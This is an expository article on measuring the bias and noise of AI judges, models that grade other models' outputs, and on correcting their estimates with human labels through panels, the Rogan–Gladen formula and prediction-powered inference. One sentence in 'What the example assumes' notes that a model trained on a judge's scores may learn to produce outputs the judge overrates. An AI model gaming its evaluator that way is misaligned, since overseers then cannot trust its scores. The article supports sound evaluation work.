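# Choosing between a predictably biased AI judge and an unbiased noisy one

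## Systematic and random error in an AI judge

An AI judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades or compares the outputs of AI systems, a practice researchers also call "LLM-as-a-judge". The judge receives a prompt, one or two answers, and marking instructions, and returns a score, a pass or fail, or the better of the two answers. People can do this work too, but expert marking is slow and expensive, and AI systems produce far more output than experts could read.

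People who oversee AI systems use judges in at least four ways. Judges estimate failure rates, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that break a safety policy, and compare systems, such as the current model and its proposed replacement. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, notes that such estimates feed directly into release decisions. Judges also decide single cases, as when a monitoring system has to block an answer or let it through. Finally, a judge can supply the reward in training by scoring the model's answers, and the training process then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, see judges as the way to extend such training from mathematics to subjects like dialect and custom, where a program cannot check the answer.

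If an AI judge scores everything a little too high, by nearly the same amount, someone can measure that bias and subtract it. This correction doesn't work for a judge that is right on average but far off on most individual cases, and only averaging many of its verdicts reduces the error. Which judge is better depends on the task, the number of cases, and how many cases a person can check.

### Bias, noise and human labels

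The distinction between systematic and random error is much older than AI. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the component of error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" across repeated measurements, and notes that a known systematic error can be corrected. It defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably, with a long-run average generally taken to be zero.

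An AI judge's bias is the part of its error that remains after averaging over many judgements of the same kind. If answers that deserve 0.60 get 0.70 on average, the bias is +0.10. Random error, or noise, varies unpredictably from one judgement to the next and averages to zero. If the judge gives three of these answers 0.66, 0.73 and 0.71, subtracting the deserved 0.60 and the bias of 0.10 leaves noise of −0.04, +0.03 and +0.01.

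The words "of the same kind" matter because most papers on AI judges use "bias" more narrowly, to mean a preference for the answer shown first, the longer answer, or answers from the judge's own model family. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) fits these preferences into the general definition by treating each as a systematic error within an identifiable group of cases. A judge that overrates long answers by as much as it underrates short ones can then be unbiased overall but biased in each group.

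Error is also defined relative to the truth. A human label is a trusted verdict, usually from a person, that stands in for the truth when somebody checks a judge. For example, an engineer might read a piece of code and mark it "broken". A calibration set consists of cases that have both a human label and a verdict from the judge, such as 200 medical answers that a nurse and the judge have each marked. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, explain why overseers need both a calibration set and the judge's verdicts on other cases. An estimate from the calibration set alone varies a lot because the set is small, while the judge's other verdicts are plentiful but biased.

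*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared scores from 33 judge configurations with workers' ratings of AI answers to tasks from the workers' own occupations. All 33 were biased relative to those ratings, 29 of them towards harshness, with a median of 1.18 points too low on a nine-point scale. Claude Opus 4.7 rated answers 3.23 points too low, but in the Arabic study, Abdoli and colleagues found the same model lenient by 6.1 percentage points. The direction of a judge's bias can therefore change with the task and the reference, and a correction measured on one task may not carry over to another.

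The Arabic study also includes a real example of this choice, between Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7. Grok's scores were only 2.0 points too generous on average because its errors went both ways and largely cancelled. But they typically differed from the expert's by 13.0 points, compared with 11.4 for Claude. The comparison is rough, since only one expert marked each answer and Grok graded only 204 of the 302 answers because the study didn't let judges grade models from their own maker.

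A judge can score consistently and still be inaccurate. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small judges score 300 answers three times each. They gave the same score all three times for 97% and 92% of the answers, but their scores were too high by an average of 23 and 9.5 points out of 100. Both judges were old models scoring the output of a tiny one, so the sizes of these errors mean little for current judges. But the more accurate judge was off by 18.6 points on average, about twice its bias, so it scored some answers too high and others too low, even though its scores barely changed on repetition. Noise across answers therefore includes more than noise across reruns, and rerunning the same judge can reduce only the latter.

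Other measurements also show more variation between judges than within a single judge. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, one judge's scores for the same answer spread by about 0.05 over ten runs on a 0–1 scale, while the scores of three different judges spread by 0.10 to 0.22. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time and with one another 76% of the time.

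### Yes-or-no verdicts

When the verdict is pass or fail, two numbers describe the judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly good outputs that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of truly bad outputs that it rejects. A judge that accepts 90 of 100 good outputs and rejects 70 of 100 bad ones has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this same judge to show that its bias depends on the model it marks. If half of a model's answers are good, the judge accepts 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60% of them, which is 10 points too many. If 75% are good, it accepts 75%, because the two kinds of mistake cancel. If 95% are good, it accepts 87%, which is 8 points too few. There are formulas for calculating the true share from the accepted one.

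Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 0.6 for the judge above, 1 for a perfect judge, and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information, such as a judge that accepts everything. Collot and colleagues show that the gap a judge measures between two systems is the true gap multiplied by J, so with a J of 0.6, a true gap of 10 points appears as 6. Plain accuracy can mislead because the more accurate judge may have the lower J. In one of their cases, about 8% of outputs broke a policy. One judge caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the compliant outputs, which gave it a J of 0.61 and an accuracy of 85%. Another caught 57% and passed 92%, which gave it a lower J of 0.49 but a higher accuracy of 90%.

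J can be low in practice. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured it for two judges marking two models' answers to mathematics and biology questions, and the eight values ranged from 0.09 to 0.67.

### Mean squared error

The usual measure for comparing a biased judge with a noisy one is mean squared error, because it counts both bias and noise. It is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the true score. If a judge's whole record is the three earlier scores of 0.66, 0.73 and 0.71, each for an answer worth 0.60, its errors are 0.06, 0.13 and 0.11, and the average of their squares is about 0.0109.

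This quantity always splits into two parts. Write T for the truth, X for the estimate, E for the average value of X, and b = E − T for the bias. Then

X − T = (X − E) + b

and squaring both sides gives

(X − T)² = (X − E)² + 2b(X − E) + b².

Now average over many judgements. The term in the middle vanishes, because X lies above E as much as below it. The average of (X − E)² is by definition the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Hence

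mean squared error = bias² + variance.

In the small record above, the bias contributes 0.0100 and the variance about 0.0009.

When an overseer averages over n cases, the variance of the random error falls by a factor of n if the errors are independent, but the bias does not change. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 two-turn questions. With one judge marking one answer to each question, the noise had mostly averaged out, and differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's final score. The paper measured each judge against the mean of a five-judge panel, so that figure leaves out any bias that all five share.

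### Two judges compared

Suppose two AI judges each score n outputs on a 0–1 scale to estimate their average quality. Judge A scores 0.10 too high on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. Judge B has no bias, but its errors have a standard deviation of 0.30.

Without correction, A has a mean squared error of 0.01 + 0.0025/n, and B has 0.09/n. A is better as long as 0.01 is less than 0.0875/n, which holds up to n = 8. From n = 9 onwards B is better, and its advantage grows with n because A's mean squared error never falls below 0.01.

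Suppose a person labels m further cases that A has also scored. The average gap between A's scores and the labels estimates A's bias, with a variance of 0.0025/m. Subtracting this estimate from A's scores makes A's mean squared error 0.0025/n + 0.0025/m, which is lower than B's 0.09/n whenever n is below 35m. With 20 labels, A has the lower error for any n below 700. The table gives the typical error, which is the square root of the mean squared error.

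| Cases averaged | A, uncorrected | A, corrected with 20 labels | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.112 | 0.051 | 0.300 |
| 8 | 0.102 | 0.021 | 0.106 |
| 9 | 0.101 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.012 | 0.030 |
| 700 | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 5,000 | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.004 |

In the single-case task (top row), A is the better judge even without correction. A may not need labels for comparing two systems either. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) point out in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a bias that is the same for every model does not change their ranking. The bias cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so A's smaller noise makes it the better judge at any n.

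These sums depend heavily on A's low noise, and the assumed figure is probably too low. A standard deviation of 0.05 is about what *MÖVE* found for reruns of a single judge, and the error across different cases is usually larger. If the noise is large, correcting the average does little for single cases. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), each of four methods needed only about 100 labelled cases to correct a judge's average score, but a rule that ignored the answers and always returned the human average would also have corrected it. Lyu and Thompson likewise removed nearly all of the average bias from their judges, but the corrected scores still explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual workers' ratings. Some of the unexplained variance is the workers' own noise, since only one worker rated each answer.

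### What it costs to know that a judge is unbiased

Beyond 700 cases, B has the smaller error if its bias is zero. As the number of cases grows, B's error approaches its bias, while corrected A's approaches 0.05/√20, or about 0.011. A hidden bias of 0.02 in B would reverse the ranking in the last row of the table.

Measuring B's bias requires labels. The average gap over m labelled cases falls within 1.96 × (standard deviation)/√m of the true bias 95% of the time. Estimating the bias to within ±0.05 therefore takes (1.96 × 0.30/0.05)² ≈ 139 labels for B and 4 for A. The number of labels grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a judge with six times the noise needs 36 times as many. These figures assume the standard deviations are known. Estimating them from the same labels raises the numbers to about 141 and 7.

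A margin of 0.05 is also far too wide. Showing that B's bias is below 0.011, and therefore that B beats an A corrected with 20 labels, takes about 2,770 labels. An overseer with that many labels could use them to correct A instead, and A would then outperform B up to roughly 97,000 cases.

The same arithmetic applies to Grok's small leniency in the Arabic study. If its errors are roughly normal, 204 graded answers are enough to estimate its bias only to within about 2.2 points, so the measured 2.0 points is as consistent with no bias as with a bias of 4.

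A judge can be nearly unbiased for one quantity and badly biased for another. In Lyu and Thompson's audit, GPT-OSS-120B had the smallest average bias, scoring answers 0.12 points too high on the nine-point scale. But its scores bunched near the pass mark, and it overstated the share of acceptable answers by 17.3 percentage points.

### What the example assumes

The case for A depends on its bias being the same in the labelled cases as in all the others. The pass-or-fail judge with a J of 0.6 already breaks this condition, since its bias changes with the quality of the model it marks. Dorner and colleagues stress that a judge's bias can depend strongly on which model it evaluates, and it can also drift over time. Training is the hardest case, because the model changes in response to the judge's verdicts and may learn to produce the outputs that the judge overrates.

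The labels must also be correct. Any systematic error in them carries over into the correction, and checking the judge against the same labels will not reveal it. Abdoli and colleagues found that their Egyptian experts marked more leniently than their Iraqi experts, so a judge corrected to match one group would look biased to the other.

B's advantage in large samples depends on its errors being independent. If a judge misreads one type of question, it gets all questions of that type wrong, and a hundred verdicts then give only as much information as far fewer independent ones. With a correlation of even 0.05 between the errors on any two cases, the variance of B's average cannot fall below 0.05 × 0.09 = 0.0045, which leaves a typical error of 0.067 however many cases B marks.

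## Reducing random error by asking again

A judge that is right on average but erratic, like judge B in the earlier example, is attractive only if its errors cancel out when averaged. The simplest approach is to ask the same judge again, and how much this helps depends on where the noise comes from.

Suppose a judge scores a chatbot's answer about a drug dose. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same prompt may return a 6 and a 7. If someone rewords the marking instructions without changing their meaning, both scores may drop to 5. The judge may also misread the answer, taking micrograms for milligrams, and mark it down on every run and under every wording. Rerunning the judge averages out only the variation between runs. Averaging over several wordings also reduces the effect of wording, but the misreading remains. Only adding a different judge or many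 other cases can reduce its effect.

### The variance of repeated verdicts

Let k verdicts on the same case each have an error with variance s², and let r be the correlation between any two of these errors. The variance of their sum has k terms of s² and k(k − 1) terms of rs². Dividing by k² gives

variance of the mean = s²[r + (1 − r)/k].

As k grows, (1 − r)/k shrinks towards zero but r stays. Dividing s² by this variance gives the number of independent verdicts that would do as well, which is the effective number of votes:

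effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)r).

This number can never exceed 1/r. If r is 0.5, ten verdicts are worth 1.8 votes and a million are worth just under 2.

When one judge is rerun on the same case, r is the share of its error variance that repeats on every run. Reruns alone can make judge B match judge A on a single case only if r is below 14%, or below 3% if A's bias has been corrected.

The real share is probably far higher. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges scored 977 Brazilian school essays three times each. Apart from each judge's general tendency to score higher or lower than the others, the judges' disagreements over particular essays made up 14.3% of the total variance, and differences between reruns made up 7.8%. That puts r at about 0.65, so unlimited reruns would reduce error only as much as about 1.5 independent votes. Even this overstates the benefit, because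 the analysis treats an essay that all 12 judges misread in the same way as a genuinely better or worse essay.

Nine of the 12 judges were consistent enough to meet the study's reliability standard with a single run, and the other three needed two runs. But on four sets of English essays, each marked by two trained people, even the best judge's error was smaller than the typical gap between the two people's marks on only one set. Sunkavalli writes that repeating the runs makes a biased estimate more precise but leaves it biased.

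Reruns are also a poor use of money when the aim is to estimate an average over many cases and there are still new cases to judge. Suppose an overseer can afford T calls to the judge and uses k of them on each case. If errors on different cases are independent, the variance of the average is s²[1 − r + rk]/T, which is smallest when k is 1.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found a similar result for safety ratings of 141 chatbot responses. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the judges' disagreements over particular responses for another 16.7%, while rerun noise added less than 0.5% to the variance of the average. Messing projected that three judges with three wordings each, run once, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single judge and wording. Using five wordings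 and eight reruns would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the single-judge cost.

### Rewording the instructions

*The Coin Flip Judge?* tests whether repetition removes the effect of wording. Two judges compared ten pairs of answers 20 times under each of two prompts with the same meaning. The majority verdict still differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and answer pair.

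Wording seems to affect each judge differently. In Messing's data, wording alone explained less than 0.5% of the variance, but the combination of wording and judge explained 12.4%. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) shows the same pattern across several languages and tasks, with 1.2% for the prompting strategy and 5.6% for its combination with the judge. An overseer therefore has to test wordings on the judge in use. How much this matters depends on the task. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) found that small changes in phrasing or model shifted the labels on business texts by 12 to 85 percentage points.

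A judge's scores can look perfectly stable when some sources of error haven't been measured. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge gave each of 20 responses the same score on two occasions. Both runs used the same prompt, so the pilot could not have shown whether wording affects the scores.

### How often judges contradict themselves

The 86% self-agreement in *The Coin Flip Judge?* is an average over questions that each judge answered 50 times, and agreement varied widely between questions. On half of the questions, no more than about 5% of the runs went against the majority, but on 28% of the questions, more than 20% did. These reversal rates are probably high for current practice, since the judges were two small, older OpenAI models and the answers were deliberately close in quality. The experiment also shuffled the order of the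 answers, so some of the reversals may come from position bias.

How consistently a judge repeats its verdict depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At a temperature of zero, the share of runs that went against the majority fell from about 14% to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at zero but as little as 70% of the time at a temperature of one. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), frontier models also changed 2–9% of their verdicts when researchers repeated the question at temperature zero or added a random string to it.

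Taking the majority of several runs makes the verdict more stable. In the 50-run experiment, the majority of three runs matched the judge's own 50-run majority about 90% of the time, and the majority of 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. On the harder half of the questions, reaching 90% agreement took 15 runs, and even 50 runs were not enough for 95%.

Taking the majority verdict over repeated runs favors the verdict the judge gives most often, so it improves accuracy on cases the judge usually gets right and reduces it on cases the judge usually gets wrong. If a judge gives the right verdict on a case 70% of the time, the majority of 11 runs is right 92% of the time. If it gives the right verdict only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 25% of the time.

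### Using the full distribution of scores

Setting a judge's temperature to zero hides its uncertainty but doesn't remove it. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score, and at temperature zero it writes the most likely one. An overseer with access to these probabilities can instead average the possible scores, weighted by probability. If a judge gives a 6 a probability of 0.55 and a 7 a probability of 0.45, the usual output is 6 but the average is 6.45. Averaging an unlimited number of reruns of that final step, sampled from these probabilities, would give the same result, but the weighted average needs only one run.

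In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the two methods on pairs of answers where people had marked the better one. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges scored one answer at a time on RewardBench, a standard test set for judges, using the average raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and that of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B from 72.2% to 79.3%.

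Nearly all of the gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o gave both answers the same most likely score in 17% of pairs, and a tie counts as half right. The average score was higher for the better answer in 72% of those pairs, which adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 4 percentage points. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found in *JudgeMoE* that scoring from the full distribution usually beats taking a single score.

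The gain shrinks when the judge writes out its reasoning first, because the model has usually settled on a score by the end of it. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores were less than half as spread out after reasoning. The probabilities after one piece of reasoning also leave out the scores that different reasoning would have led to, and capturing those requires rerunning the judge in full.

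### Panels of different judges

A different model might not share the first one's misreadings, so many overseers use a panel of models and take the majority vote. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that nine frontier judges provide only about two effective votes. Under the formula above, exactly two effective votes from nine judges corresponds to an r of about 0.44.

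The figure comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. At that correlation, the panel is worth 2.18 independent votes, and a larger panel of similar models could reach only about 2.6. On RewardBench, the correlation was 0.44 and the panel was worth 1.99 votes.

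Ambiguous items don't fully explain why the judges err together. On items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel of nine was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. New wordings and a higher temperature barely changed the number of independent votes, and having the judges write out their reasoning lowered it to 1.94.

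The panel also did no better overall than its best member. It scored 72.0% against 71.8% on the main dataset and 2.5 to 6.5 points lower on the other three. But finding the best member takes human labels, so an overseer without any may still prefer the panel to a judge picked at random. More sophisticated voting rules helped little, and the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Liu and colleagues did somewhat better by varying each judge's weight from example to example. Their method beat the strongest single judge in 12 of 16 settings, though the average gain in rank correlation was only 0.039.

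Newer models share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. The errors of ten judges built from five small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.21, so those judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes.

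More effective votes do not guarantee a more accurate panel. When Hossain and colleagues added five weak judges to six frontier ones, the number of effective votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of just three frontier judges from different companies reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, about safety, the eleven-judge panel was the most accurate. Effective votes measure how much the judges' errors average out, and a panel of independent but poor judges can still be less accurate than one good judge.

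Shared errors also distort comparisons between systems. Ten judges marking 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes, but far fewer than 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. On one category of questions, a test that treated the votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of samples, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that marking more pairs does not remove the differences between judges.

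### Fourteen judges or a model of their errors

If most judges lean the same way, a panel keeps their bias. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study from the National University of Singapore, compared voting with correcting that bias directly. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then each judged all of the feedback as valid or invalid. People had labelled the feedback from six of the models. The aim was to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid.

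Most of the judges were strongly biased toward accepting feedback. They accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones, for a Youden's J of only about 0.2. All 14 judges accepted the same 26% of the invalid comments, so counting votes could not distinguish these from valid comments that all 14 accepted.

Majority voting helped little at first, partly because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable. It worked much better after the researchers repaired most of these. A "minority veto", which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges reject it, worked better still.

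| Method | Largest error in the estimated share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, repaired data | 4.8 |
| Minority veto, repaired data | 2.8 |
| Regression, no labelled datasets | 15.8 |
| Regression, five labelled datasets | 1.2 |

The veto succeeds because its two kinds of mistake happen to nearly cancel for most of the labelled models. It accepted 95.5% of valid comments and rejected only 30.9% of invalid ones. At these rates, the mistakes cancel when about 94% of the feedback is valid, and five of the six labelled models had between 92.8% and 95.4% valid feedback. If the same rates held for a model with only 70% valid feedback, the veto's estimate would be 88%.

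The regression takes the quality of each model into account. It gives each judge a sensitivity v and a specificity w, and each model a true share g of valid feedback. The judge should then accept a share of

gv + (1 − g)(1 − w).

The regression estimates 42 unknowns from 196 observed acceptance rates, one for each pairing of 14 judges with 14 models. It fails without labels because good feedback and lenient judges both produce high acceptance rates. Labelled datasets help by constraining the judges' error rates. One was enough for the regression to match the best vote, and with five its error fell to 1.2 points, less than half the veto's error.

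The two figures are not fully comparable. Fitting on five datasets leaves only one model for testing, so 1.2 is the average of six separate errors, while the veto's 2.8 is the worst of six. But the researchers chose the veto's threshold of four using the same six models, which makes its result look better. Labelling five datasets, each with roughly 900 to 1,200 comments, took about 200 hours of work. The regression also assumes that a judge has the same error rates for every model it marks, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that these could vary with the model and the type of mistake.

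## Correcting a biased average with human labels

The regression in the Singapore study had to estimate the judges' error rates and the quality of the feedback together. An overseer with a calibration set for a single judge can count that judge's errors directly, then correct the judge's average with one line of algebra. This helps when only the average matters, such as when estimating the share of a chatbot's answers that follow a policy or the share of comparisons that a model wins.

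### How the pass rate depends on the true rate

As in the regression, let v be the judge's sensitivity and w its specificity. If a share θ of the outputs is truly good, the judge's pass rate is

p = vθ + (1 − w)(1 − θ).

Collecting the terms in θ, and writing J for Youden's J (v + w − 1), gives

p = Jθ + (1 − w).

Even if no output is good, the judge passes a share 1 − w of them, where w is its specificity. Each percentage point increase in the true share of good outputs, θ, raises the pass rate, p, by only J points, where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.7, then J is 0.4 and p = 0.4θ + 0.3.

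| True rate θ | Judge's pass rate p | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.38 | +0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.62 | −0.18 |

This judge's average is unbiased only when half of the outputs are good. Any imperfect judge has zero bias at only one true rate, θ = (1 − w)/(2 − v − w). For the earlier judge, with a sensitivity v of 0.9 and a specificity w of 0.7, that rate is 0.75.

A yes-or-no judge can therefore be unbiased but noisy, like judge B, only for systems of one particular quality. Suppose an engineer checks the 0.7 judge on a model that is right half of the time, finds no bias, and adopts it. If the next model is right 80% of the time, the same judge's verdicts give a pass rate of 62%. The average can be biased in this way even if the mistakes in single verdicts are entirely random, as if a weighted coin reversed 30% of them. Mistakes on good outputs lower the pass rate and mistakes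 on bad outputs raise it, so they cancel only when the two kinds are equally common.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the same equation for θ gives

θ = (p + w − 1)/J.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 in the *American Journal of Epidemiology*. They wanted to estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones. An AI judge's pass rate takes the place of the share of people who test positive.

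Take the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and suppose it passes 60% of a model's answers. Then J is 0.6, and

θ = (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 0.30/0.60 = 0.50.

Only half of the answers are good. The numerator subtracts the 30 points that the judge would report for a model with no good answers, and dividing by J expands the judge's narrower range of averages to the full range from 0 to 100%.

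The formula can return impossible values. If the same judge passed 28% of the answers, the estimate would be −0.03, which Lee and colleagues' code would report as zero. If J is zero, the pass rate is the same for every model, so the formula can't give an estimate.

The same correction works for more than two grades, but it needs many more error rates. With six grades, the overseer has to estimate how often the judge gives each grade to outputs that deserve each of the six, which takes 30 independent numbers instead of two. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that overused the middle grades when grading 1,000 papers, with 200 more papers for calibration. The raw count of "weak accept" verdicts was 312, the true count was 250, and the corrected count was 265. The correction removed most of the bias but raised the standard error of that count from 2.4 to 11.8.

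### Where the uncertainty comes from

The corrected estimate depends on three measured quantities, and each has its own sampling error. The pass rate comes from n outputs that only the judge has marked. The sensitivity comes from the m₁ good outputs in the calibration set, and the specificity from the m₀ bad ones. The variance of the estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²w(1 − w)/m₀ + θ²v(1 − v)/m₁]/J².

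In the worked case, with 1,000 judged outputs and 100 calibration outputs of each kind, the three terms are 0.00024, 0.00053 and 0.00023. Their sum divided by 0.36 is 0.00275, so the 95% interval is 0.50 ± 0.10. The calibration set accounts for three quarters of this variance, so unlimited further verdicts would narrow the margin only to ±0.09.

The formula divides by J, so a one-point error in the pass rate becomes an error of 1/J points in the estimate. Variance is measured in squared units, so it grows by a factor of 1/J². The next table keeps the same sample sizes and a true rate of 0.5.

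| Sensitivity and specificity | J | 1/J² | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 | ±6.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.8 | ±10.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 6.3 | ±17.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 25 | ±37.3 |

With the weakest judge, a result of 50% is compatible with anything from 13% to 87%. Real judges can be even weaker. The lowest J Fiedler measured was 0.09, where a one-point error in the pass rate moves the estimate by about 11 points.

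Correction therefore reduces bias but adds variance. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis in which the epidemiologist Greiner found that the corrected estimate can have a higher mean squared error than the raw one when the true rate is near the value at which the judge's raw rate is already correct. For the judge in the worked case, with 200 calibration labels, the raw pass rate has the lower error when the true rate is between about 0.63 and 0.87. An overseer who doesn't know the true rate can't assume it is in that range, and the raw error grows quickly outside it. At a true rate of 0.5, the raw estimate's mean squared error is nearly four times that of the corrected one.

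Dividing by an estimated J also leaves a small bias in the corrected figure. Lee and colleagues show that, for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, this bias is smaller than the uncorrected figure's bias once the calibration set has more than roughly 9 labels if the judge's accuracy is 0.7, or 30 labels if it is 0.6.

The choice of outputs to label also affects the variance. If most outputs are bad, errors in the estimated specificity matter more, so the overseer should label more bad outputs. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten outputs of each kind to get rough estimates of the two error rates, then using those estimates to divide the remaining labels between good and bad outputs. This requires a way to find likely good and bad outputs before a person has read them.

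### Testing the correction

Lee and colleagues tested the correction in a simulation with the same judge. For each of 21 true rates from 0 to 1, they drew 1,000 test cases and 200 calibration cases, and repeated this 10,000 times. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true rate in 95% of repetitions. Intervals around the corrected estimate did so about 95% of the time at every true rate, while those around the raw pass rate almost never did at all but a few true rates.

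The raw intervals fail because they account only for sampling error. With 1,000 cases they extend about 3 points either way, but this judge's bias exceeds 3 points whenever the true rate is more than 7.5 points from 0.75. A larger test set would make the failure worse by narrowing the intervals without reducing the bias. The simulation is designed to satisfy the correction's main assumption, that the judge has the same error rates in the calibration and test sets.

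The researchers tested the correction on real data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They estimated the win rates of six models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and the users' votes as the truth. They split the comparisons at random 100 times, each time using 10% for calibration and the rest for testing. The raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits.

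But those intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, while the true win rates of neighbouring models differed by as little as 6 points. The noise affected the rankings, which the researchers checked with three other judges.

| Judge | Labelled share | Correct ranking, raw | Correct ranking, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
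| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw verdicts ranked the models correctly in most splits, so a correction based on few labels mainly added noise. With four times as many labels, correcting worked better. The raw figure fell from 86% to 61% in that row because the extra labels came out of the test set.

Raw judge scores can mislead even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when the judge's agreement with people was "almost perfect", probably because such a judge has so little noise that even a small bias can produce a statistically significant difference.

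### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen formula is designed for yes-or-no verdicts. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, known as PPI, that also works for scores and assumes nothing about how the judge makes mistakes. PPI measures the judge's average error on the labelled cases and subtracts it, as in the correction of judge A.

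The correction uses n outputs with only the judge's score and m outputs with both a score and a human label. The labelled outputs must be a random sample from the same population as the others.

1. Average the judge's scores on the n unlabelled outputs.
2. On each labelled output, subtract the human label from the judge's score, and average the differences.
3. Subtract the average difference from the average score. This is the estimate.
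4. Divide the variance of the scores by n and the variance of the differences by m, and add the two.
5. Multiply the square root of this sum by 1.96 to get the 95% margin.

The output is the estimate with its margin of error. If the judge is accurate or its bias is nearly constant, the differences in step 2 vary little, so a small labelled set is enough to estimate their average well, as it was for judge A.

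Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on problems from several sciences, such as estimating the share of galaxies that are spiral from images and the loss of forest in the Amazon. In every case, the interval computed by treating the machine's predictions as true did not contain the right answer.

### PPI++ and the weight λ

PPI always subtracts the judge's full average error, which can add more noise than it removes when the judge is poor. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) adds a weight, λ, that sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. It uses the same inputs as PPI.

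1. Average the human labels on the m labelled outputs.
2. Average the judge's scores on the unlabelled outputs, and subtract the judge's average on the labelled ones.
3. Compute λ = C/[(1 + m/n)S], where C is the covariance of scores and labels on the labelled outputs and S is the variance of the scores on all outputs.
4. Multiply the gap from step 2 by λ and add it to the average label. This is the estimate.
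5. Let D be the variance of (label − λ × score) on the labelled outputs. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of λ²S/n + D/m.

The method returns the average of the human labels alone when λ = 0 and is identical to PPI when λ = 1. If the scores are unrelated to the labels, their covariance is close to zero, and so is λ.

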